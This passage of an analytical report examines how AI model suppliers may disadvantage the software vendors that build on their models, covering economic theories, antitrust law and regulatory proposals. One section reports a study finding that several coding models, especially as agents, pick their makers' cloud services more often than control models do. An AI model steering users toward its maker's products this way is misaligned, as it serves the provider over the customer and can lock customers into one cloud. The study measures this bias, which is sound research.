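| Google | 0.27 | Strongest incentive to discriminate |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | Strong incentive |
| Microsoft | Not calculated | Able to discriminate, but restrained in practice |
| Anthropic, consumer products | 0.02 | Weak incentive |
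| Anthropic, programming tools | Not calculated | Elevated risk, no evidence of discrimination |

Google has the most to gain from disadvantaging vendors because it owns so many products that could favor its models, including its search engine, Android, Chrome and its office software. OpenAI is second because ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. Microsoft has a similar reach, but it has added Claude to its products alongside OpenAI's models. Anthropic earns about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and its API, so it has more to lose by serving vendors badly, except in programming, where Claude Code competes directly with tools that run on the same API.

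The ranking is plausible, but the numbers do not follow from the formula. With the values Besanson lists for Google, the gap could not exceed about 0.08 for any market shares. Solving for the rivals' service, as in the example above, gives no discrimination in Google's favor. The ranking depends mainly on a separate score that is not in the formula, which measures how widely each company's own products reach customers.

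Besanson calls the result a comparative mapping of risks, not an estimate, and acknowledges that several values, including α and η, are based on judgment. The paper's description of Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own is also out of date, since Microsoft released its first MAI-Code model for Copilot two months after the paper.

The theory assumes a single supplier, so competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google enters only through η. It also assumes that all the rival vendors are identical, so it cannot explain why a supplier would cut off one vendor and keep serving another.

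Measurements would be more useful than better guesses at the values. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a supplier's own product and its API at the same time of day, repeating this for months, and comparing speed, errors and limits. The comparison would be imperfect because the supplier's product adds its own instructions and stored text. As of April 2026, nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind.

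### When one owner for model and application helps

A supplier that owns an application can also have good reasons to invest in it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares separate and joint ownership of a supplier and a vendor. In the first period, the vendor adapts the supplier's model for its customers, and in the second, a rival supplier appears. The vendor's experience with the first model makes further work on that model cheaper but does not help with the rival's.

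Separate ownership causes two problems. The vendor pays a fee for every unit of use, so it keeps only part of what an improvement earns and makes fewer improvements. In the illustrations, each unit of use brings in 5 and the high fee is 2.5, which halves the vendor's effort. The supplier may also withhold tools and documentation because they would make it easier for the vendor to adopt the rival's model later.

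Joint ownership removes the fee and the reason for secrecy. But in the main version of the theory, it also commits the application to the owner's model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The table applies the formulas to the values in the illustrations, with learning strengths of 0.05 and 0.2. The numbers measure the quality of the application, which in this theory also equals how much people use it:

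| Learning | Ownership | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Separate | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| Weak | Joint | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong | Separate | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Strong | Joint | 6.3 | 14.1 |

When learning is weak, the independent vendor moves to the rival's model in the second period and makes a much better application than the joint company can. When learning is strong, the supplier withholds documentation to keep the vendor from leaving, which makes the application worse in both periods than it would be under joint ownership.

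With these values, a merger raises the two companies' combined profit if the strength of learning is above about 0.12, but customers gain only if it is above about 0.17. Between those levels, a merger would be profitable but leave customers worse off.

The theory assumes the two suppliers' models start out equally capable, so the rival's model is "better" only because it is cheaper to adapt. If it were also more capable, refusing to use it would presumably do more harm. In an extension of the theory, the merged company can use the rival's model for part of its work, and customers then do at least as well as they would if the company used only the owner's model. SpaceX's Grok Build resembles this version, since it kept Claude and GPT as options.

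Xu and colleagues model only one vendor, so the merged company has no other vendors to disadvantage. Besanson models the other vendors but omits the gain from removing the fee between a supplier and its application. Neither theory can therefore show whether customers are better off overall when a supplier enters its vendors' market. For programming tools, the answer depends on whether Claude Code and Codex improved by more than rival tools lost.

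### Whether models favor their makers' services

Besanson also considers assistants that choose outside tools for their users. A supplier can direct requests to its own tools, and has more incentive to do so when users are inattentive or cannot see how the assistant chose. Something similar can happen when a model writes software, because the program often needs a cloud service for storage, messaging or speech, and the model's maker may sell one.

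Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this with 20 programming scenarios in which several companies' services could do the job. To send messages between programs, for example, a model could use Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's service, among others. The researchers tested ten models linked to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM or Alibaba, counting OpenAI's models as linked to Microsoft because the two companies are partners.

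A model might often choose Google's messaging service because the service is good, so the researchers gave the same tasks to three control models with no known link to any of the five groups, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. They measured bias as the difference between the rate at which a model chose its own group's services and the rate at which the controls chose them. As an agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 32.2 percent for the controls, a bias of 39.2 percentage points.

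Each model wrote single pieces of code, 15,600 in all across the 13 models. Ten of the models also worked as agents with tools, writing ten related files in each of 2,000 runs. The table gives the difference from the controls, in percentage points, for the seven linked models that did both:

| Model | Linked services | Single pieces of code | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
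| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |

Six of the ten linked models showed a statistically significant bias toward their own group in single pieces of code, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose their makers' services less often than the controls did. For both Google and OpenAI, the cheaper model was more biased than the flagship. When the researchers counted only OpenAI's own services and excluded Microsoft's, GPT-5.4's bias as an agent fell to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

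Working as an agent increased the bias in most models. This could have been partly because agents knew about all ten files from the start, so the researchers asked three models to write the same ten files in one response, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services in 43 percent of the main files, compared with 79 percent as an agent on the same type of request. GPT-5.4 Mini's choices changed much less.

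Early choices also carried over to unrelated parts of a program. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it also chose Google 90 percent of the time in later files that did not depend on the first. In comparable runs, the figure was 92 percent for Gemini and 45 percent for the controls. A customer who accepted the first file without much thought could end up with a whole program tied to one company's cloud.

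A vendor that controls its harness can influence these choices by telling the model which services the customer has approved. Just listing the alternatives did not reliably remove the bias. But when the list left out the model's own group, four of the models, acting as agents, chose that group's services less than 1 percent of the time, even though the instructions allowed unlisted services.

The experiment does not show that any company trained its model to favor its own products. The bias could also come from a model having seen more of its maker's documentation, or from differences in the services' popularity and maturity. The researchers tested only Python tasks, used models that newer ones have since replaced, and identified each service by names and code in the programs. They did not test Claude or study whether suppliers give competing applications worse service, which is the subject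 of Besanson's formula. The bias they found would mainly hurt rival cloud companies and customers who later want to switch providers, rather than makers of code editors.

### How the predictions fit the cases

Slack's terms fit Besanson's theory most closely, although Salesforce was supplying messages rather than a model. Among the model suppliers, Anthropic fits the extension to restricted models because it used Mythos 5 in its own security scanner before most other vendors could build on the model. The start of Project Glasswing does not fit, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to competitors while its own scanner ran on a weaker model.

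Two cases fit the prediction that suppliers treat customers well when those customers are valuable or can easily switch. Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity after SpaceX bought Cursor, when Cursor could have sent its users to Grok. Copilot kept a wide choice of outside models even though Microsoft could have favored its own. Cursor's decision to train Composer also makes sense as a way to make it easier to leave its suppliers, though vendors do not have that option in the theory.

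The theory only partly explains why Anthropic cut off Windsurf. Anthropic had relatively little revenue to lose, but it acted mainly because of Windsurf's likely buyer, a factor left out of a theory that treats vendors as identical. OpenAI's notice to Cursor is harder to explain, because OpenAI risked a lot of revenue by withdrawing from a vendor that could easily send its traffic elsewhere.

Besanson's formula covers only the quality of service, so it does not apply to Claude Code's price advantage over Cursor. It also does not apply to the cost of long agent jobs at GitHub and JetBrains or to the government's order in June, because neither involved discrimination by a supplier.

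The legal cases show a different limit of Besanson's theory, in which a vendor has nothing the supplier wants except its fee and its customers. Anthropic entered the lawyers' market but then connected Claude to products from Thomson Reuters and Harvey, because access to them made Claude more useful to lawyers.

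## What competition law and regulation require of model suppliers

A supplier can profit from disadvantaging a vendor without breaking the law. Companies in the United States and the European Union may generally choose their customers, and competition law makes them supply a rival only in narrow circumstances. Most of these exceptions apply only to companies with very great market power, and probably no model supplier has enough. Vendors have better arguments under European law than under US law, particularly about price.

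### The American test for refusing to supply

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on monopolies, allows a company to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices. It forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly through anticompetitive conduct, which occasionally includes refusing to deal with a rival.

In the leading case, *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen. For years the company had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then canceled the ticket and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at the retail price. The company offered no efficiency justification.

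In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a New York law firm's antitrust claim against Verizon. The firm had accused Verizon of filling competing phone companies' orders after its own, much as a vendor might accuse a model supplier of giving its own tool better service. The Court described Aspen as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished it from Verizon's case. The ski company in Aspen had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, turned down its own retail price, and withheld something it already sold to the public. Verizon dealt with its rivals only because a telecommunications law required it to, and it did not sell the services in question to anyone else.

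Windsurf's loss of Claude resembles Aspen more than Trinko in that Anthropic had chosen to sell to Windsurf, Windsurf said it had offered to pay for the full capacity, and Anthropic kept selling the same models to other vendors. But the Aspen verdict depended on the inference that the ski company gave up profit to weaken its rival. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could sell Windsurf's share to other customers and probably give up very little profit. It also had a business reason, since it did not want to supply OpenAI.

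A vendor might argue instead that a frontier model is an "essential facility," which its owner must share. Some lower courts had developed this doctrine, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Trinko that it had never recognized the doctrine and that the doctrine serves no purpose where access exists. Windsurf, for example, could still buy Gemini, and it could buy some Claude capacity from resellers.

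Even a vendor that won its case would need a workable remedy. A court that ordered Anthropic to supply Windsurf would have to decide the price, the capacity, and how soon Windsurf should receive each new model. The Supreme Court objected in Trinko that forced sharing makes courts act as "central planners," a role they are ill suited to.

### European tests for a refusal

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice set a strict test for refusals to supply in its 1998 Bronner judgment. A small Austrian newspaper wanted to pay to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only one that covered the country. The Court held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service indispensable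 to the newspaper's business.

Home delivery was not indispensable, because the newspaper could be sold in shops and sent by post, even if these worked less well. Showing that it was too small to afford its own network was not enough; the newspaper had to show that a second network would not be viable even for a publisher with a circulation comparable to its competitor's. By the same reasoning, a judge would ask not whether Windsurf could build another frontier model but whether a company of Anthropic's size could, as OpenAI and Google have done.

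An older case, Commercial Solvents (1974), is more helpful to existing customers. A dominant maker of a raw material for a tuberculosis drug stopped supplying a drug manufacturer after deciding to make the drug itself, and the Court found an abuse. A vendor could cite this case if a dominant supplier cut it off to promote the supplier's own programming tool. Neither Windsurf nor Cursor fits that description well, since each supplier acted because of the vendor's new or expected owner and had previously sold to the vendor despite competing with it.

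The Court's Android Auto judgment of February 2025 is probably the best precedent for vendors. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The app could operate without Android Auto, so a claim for access would have failed the Bronner test. The Court held that the refusal could still be an abuse, because Google had developed the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own, and access would make the charging app more attractive to customers.

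A model API also exists for other companies to use. If a court treated it as a platform of this kind, a vendor would not have to prove that the model was indispensable. The judgment would be less helpful to a tool such as OpenCode that wants to use Claude at the subscription price, because Anthropic reserves subscription logins mainly for its own applications. Under the judgment, a dominant company may also refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or integrity, and charge an appropriate fee for making an app compatible.

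### When the supplier undercuts the vendor

Cursor's complaint would be about price rather than refusal to supply. WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* describes the classic price squeeze, in which a supplier with monopoly power raises its wholesale price to a competitor while cutting its own retail price. In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), competitors of AT&T's California subsidiary accused it of a price squeeze and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court.

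In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, the US Supreme Court treated the supplier's duty to sell to its rivals and its retail price as separate questions. According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Puts the Squeeze on Price Squeeze Claims*, a supplier with no duty to sell to its rivals need not leave them a profit margin unless its retail price is predatory. Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Rejects Price Squeeze Claim in Pacific Bell v linkLine* explains that a predatory price is below an appropriate measure of the supplier's own cost, and that the supplier must also be likely to recover its losses later.

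European courts compare the supplier's wholesale and retail prices directly. In Deutsche Telekom (2010), the Court of Justice asked whether the company could have sold its own retail service without a loss if it had paid the wholesale price it charged competitors. In TeliaSonera (2011), the Court held that such a margin squeeze is an abuse in its own right, so the wholesale product need not be indispensable. The supplier must be dominant in the wholesale market, and the squeeze must at least potentially harm competition.

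The earlier example of a $200 programming plan shows how much this difference matters. The average subscriber used $364 of tokens at list price, which cost the supplier about $55 to serve. A US court would compare the $200 fee with the $55 and probably find no predatory price. A European court would compare the fee with what a vendor pays for the same tokens:

| Price the vendor pays for tokens | Vendor's token bill | Left from a $200 fee |
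|---|---|---|
| List price | $364 | −$164 |
| 30 percent below list | $255 | −$55 |
| 50 percent below list | $182 | $18 |

The vendor needs a discount of about 45 percent to cover the cost of its tokens, and a 50 percent discount leaves it only $18 for staff and all other expenses. If real usage resembles the example and the supplier is dominant, a vendor that sells to individuals would have a serious claim.

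A claim based on the prices Anthropic charges large companies would be weaker. These customers pay API prices for tokens plus a fee of about $20 per seat. A vendor that pays list price can therefore match the token charge and have about $20 per seat to cover its other costs. An authority would have to decide whether to test individual plans separately or average them with sales to companies, and that choice could reverse the result.

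### Dominance, substitutes and contracts

A vendor would find it hardest to prove that its supplier has enough market power. In a 1945 case about aluminum, a US appeals court considered a 90 percent market share enough for a monopoly, doubted that 60 or 64 percent was enough, and thought 33 percent clearly was not. EU courts presume dominance at 50 percent, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40 percent.

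In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, Anthropic had 32 percent of enterprise model use and 42 percent of use for programming. Those shares would fall well short of monopoly power in the United States, but a European authority that treated models for programming as a separate market might at least consider whether Anthropic was dominant. PitchBook's figure of 54 percent for Claude Code does not measure sales to vendors. OpenAI's gains with Astra also suggest that Anthropic's lead was not secure.

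EU law can treat several companies as dominant together if they act as one. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic do, because Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity within hours of OpenAI's notice that it would leave. That offer and Cursor's own Composer models would also make it hard to argue that OpenAI's models were indispensable.

OpenAI's right to end the contract after a change of owner would probably defeat a claim for breach of contract, but it would not protect a dominant company from competition law. The clause would still help OpenAI explain its decision, because it concerned the buyer's identity.

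Some national laws apply even to suppliers that are not dominant. Germany's competition act, for example, protects companies that depend on a supplier and lack sufficient, reasonable alternatives. A small vendor that had built its product around Claude might argue that it could not adapt to GPT in time. It would need evidence of how hard switching would be, such as failed tests on GPT and the weeks of engineering needed to fix them.

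### The Data Act and the rules for large platforms

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers leave. A provider can require no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and let the customer take its data. From January 2027, providers cannot charge for switching. The Act probably covers model APIs, because it defines data processing services broadly.

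As Constantin noted in Cursor's case, these switching rules do not help a customer whose provider leaves, because the customer's decision to switch triggers the provider's duties. The Act does not require the provider to keep selling. If Windsurf had served European customers from a European company and wanted to move from Claude to Gemini, Anthropic might have had to help, but Windsurf could not have used the rules to delay Anthropic from ending the supply.

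The Act also prohibits imposing contracts that allow termination at unreasonably short notice, but this rule covers only terms about data. To rely on it, a vendor would have to persuade a court that a contract for model output is a contract about data.

The Act lets providers withhold trade secrets and intellectual property even when a vendor leaves voluntarily. A vendor that has adapted a closed model on its supplier's servers could therefore take its training examples with it, but probably not the adapted model.

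#### Gatekeepers in Europe and designated companies in Britain

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms called gatekeepers. It covers a fixed list of services, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not generative AI as a separate category. The European Commission could try to treat a model API as a cloud service. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Act, but there is no public sign that it has designated a model API.

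Designation would help vendors less than they might expect. Gatekeepers must offer fair and nondiscriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. A more useful rule would forbid a gatekeeper from using nonpublic data that business customers generate on its service to compete with them. That could stop a supplier from studying a vendor's API traffic to improve its own programming tool.

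Britain's regime is more flexible because it has no fixed list of services. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, then write rules for it, including rules on fair terms. By the end of 2025 it had designated Google in search and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covered Google's AI-generated answers but not the Gemini assistant, and none of the designations covered the sale of models to vendors.

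Anthropic may now be large enough for the British regime, which requires annual sales of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the United Kingdom. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, or roughly £25 billion at $1.33 to the pound. But the CMA must also assess market power over at least the next five years, which is difficult when the leading model can change within months.

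### What the authorities have examined

In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received combinations of equity, revenue shares, consultation rights and some exclusivity, and that the AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI companies to switch clouds and for others to obtain computing power and skilled workers. They did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the report covered what OpenAI and Anthropic buy rather than what they sell to software vendors.

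The CMA's 2023 report on foundation models addressed the vendors' problem more directly. It proposed non-binding principles that included continuing access to key inputs and fair dealing, without anticompetitive bundling or suppliers favoring their own products. An update in April 2024 identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. The CMA also reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the two cloud partnerships with Anthropic, and concluded that none of them counted as a merger it could investigate.

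In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation concerns AI safety, not access to models, according to Walker (2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The focus appears to be the same in Europe, where Cyprus News Agency reported on December 4 that OpenAI and Anthropic could expect EU investigations over incidents that summer (2026, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*).

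Competition authorities have been more active toward chip companies. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to companies and now competes with them in data center chips. Arm's position closely resembles Anthropic's position toward Cursor, so the case could indicate how the FTC views a supplier that enters its customers' market.

The US Justice Department is also examining a deal that could affect vendors' alternatives to closed models, Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. Bologa describes concerns that Nvidia could tie the site's developers to its own chips and software. EU merger review normally applies only if at least two of the companies involved each have more than €250 million in EU sales. Hugging Face has only about $150 million in annual revenue, so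 the deal might not be reviewed there, even though its price seems to justify a review.

No authority is publicly known to have opened a case about a supplier withdrawing a model from a vendor or giving a vendor worse service. A conventional case might also come too late. Besanson estimates that antitrust enforcement takes five to ten years, and the model in dispute would be long out of date by then.

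### A duty to provide equal service

Besanson and Marcelo Celani proposed a faster approach in February 2026, which they called Neutral Inference. Regulators would apply it only to suppliers that compete with their customers, can treat them unequally without changing prices, and are difficult to replace. Suppliers would have to meet three requirements:

- **Equal service:** a supplier could not give its own products materially better speed or reliability than comparable customers get.
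- **Transparent routing:** when a model chooses outside tools, the supplier would record the options, the choice, and any commercial relationship that influenced it.
- **Nondiscriminatory terms:** comparable buyers would get comparable terms and a quick way to resolve disputes.

Auditors would regularly run the kind of comparison described in the previous section. They might flag a difference of more than 15 percent in the slowest response times or the share of refused requests if it persists over a week. For example, suppose 95 percent of responses begin within 10 seconds for Claude Code but within 12 seconds for a comparable vendor. The supplier would have to explain the 20 percent difference. It could have a good reason, such as locating its application beside the machines that run the model. Without one, it could face temporary orders and penalties based on its revenue from selling model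 use.

In April, Besanson added requirements for suppliers that keep a stronger model from most customers. These suppliers would have to publish their reasons, give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set technical conditions for wider release. A safety restriction that met these requirements would be presumed lawful.

Under the proposal, Anthropic would have had to justify giving its own security scanner Mythos 5 before most other vendors could build on the model. But Windsurf might have gained nothing, because Anthropic could argue that a company OpenAI was about to buy was not comparable to other customers. Cursor's price disadvantage would probably have remained too, because the rule on terms compares a supplier's rivals with its other customers, and Cursor could pay the same list price as those customers while Claude Code subscribers paid far less.

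The method for choosing which suppliers to regulate also needs work. Besanson lists Google and OpenAI as meeting all four conditions. One of these is demonstrated discrimination, based on a measured gap in service or on restricted access to a stronger model, but the gaps listed for the two companies are not measurements. The estimated benefits are just as uncertain. Besanson multiplies numbers of users by an assumed loss, which is about $12 for each Google user. For 5 billion users, that would give $60 billion a year, but Besanson lists $45 billion.

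### Safety and investment

A duty to supply could make it harder for a supplier to act quickly against misuse. If Anthropic suspects that someone is using a vendor's account to distill Claude or help hackers, serious harm could occur during a week spent proving it to a regulator. The proposal exempts measures to prevent abuse, but someone must still check that a supplier is not using the exemption to weaken a rival. A regulator could let the supplier cut off access first and justify it afterward. That would protect the public better, but an innocent vendor could lose its customers during the review.

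A rule that every company with a comparable need must have access to a dangerous model would also create more places from which the model could leak. Unauthorized users reportedly reached Mythos even when few organizations had it. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, however, reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer believes competition can itself reduce risk. Customers can more easily leave an unsafe supplier if they have good alternatives.

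The U.S. Supreme Court also warned in *Trinko* that forcing a company to share what it builds may give both the company and its rivals less reason to invest. Cursor's history gives this argument some support. It developed its own model, Composer, partly to avoid depending on Anthropic and OpenAI, and it might have spent less on Composer if it had been guaranteed access to their models on good terms. But vendors also invest less if they expect a supplier to give them worse service as soon as they succeed.

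Besanson therefore recommends allowing suppliers a limited advantage for their own products instead of requiring exact equality. The suggested tolerance of 10 to 15 percent is a judgment and does not follow from the theory.

### Policies that help vendors and policies that backfire

Governments could also try to increase competition among vendors or subsidize computing. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, examine both approaches in a theory with one supplier and two vendors. The vendors pay to adapt the supplier's model with their own data, then pay again whenever customers use it. Demand for the first vendor's product is:

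d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

Here p is price and q is quality. θₚ measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper product, and θ_q measures how readily they switch to a higher-quality one. A rule that made prices easier to compare would raise θₚ, and a rule against exaggerated claims about AI products would raise θ_q.

More price competition among vendors can leave their customers worse off. Suppose an improvement would cost a vendor $6,000 and attract 1,000 customers. It is worth making if the vendor earns $10 from each customer, but not if competition reduces that to $4. Customers then pay less, but they get a worse product. In the theory, they lose overall when adapting a model is cheap, because vendors would otherwise have done a lot of it. When adaptation is expensive, vendors do little of it anyway, so the lower prices matter more to customers than the lost improvements.

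| Policy | Customers | Vendors | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition among vendors | Gain if adaptation is expensive, lose if it is cheap | Can gain or lose | Loses if competition on quality is strong, otherwise gains |
| More quality competition among vendors | Gain | Lose | Gains |
| Subsidies for the supplier's computing | Gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if adaptation is cheap | Lose if computing is expensive, otherwise gain | Gains |

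Vendors can gain from more price competition because the supplier may respond by charging them less. They lose from more quality competition because each has to spend more to keep up with the other, while the supplier charges more for adapting the model. Subsidies can also hurt vendors by encouraging them to spend more on data and by raising the price they pay to use the model.

These results come from the paper's formal propositions. Some of its practical advice is the opposite of what they imply. For example, the paper recommends subsidies where preparing data is expensive, as in health care and finance.

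The theory also does not cover the conflict between Cursor and Anthropic, because the supplier in the theory does not sell a competing application. It suggests that if a government wants to help vendors, it should be wary of giving money to their suppliers, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of requiring a supplier to treat vendors as favorably as its own products.
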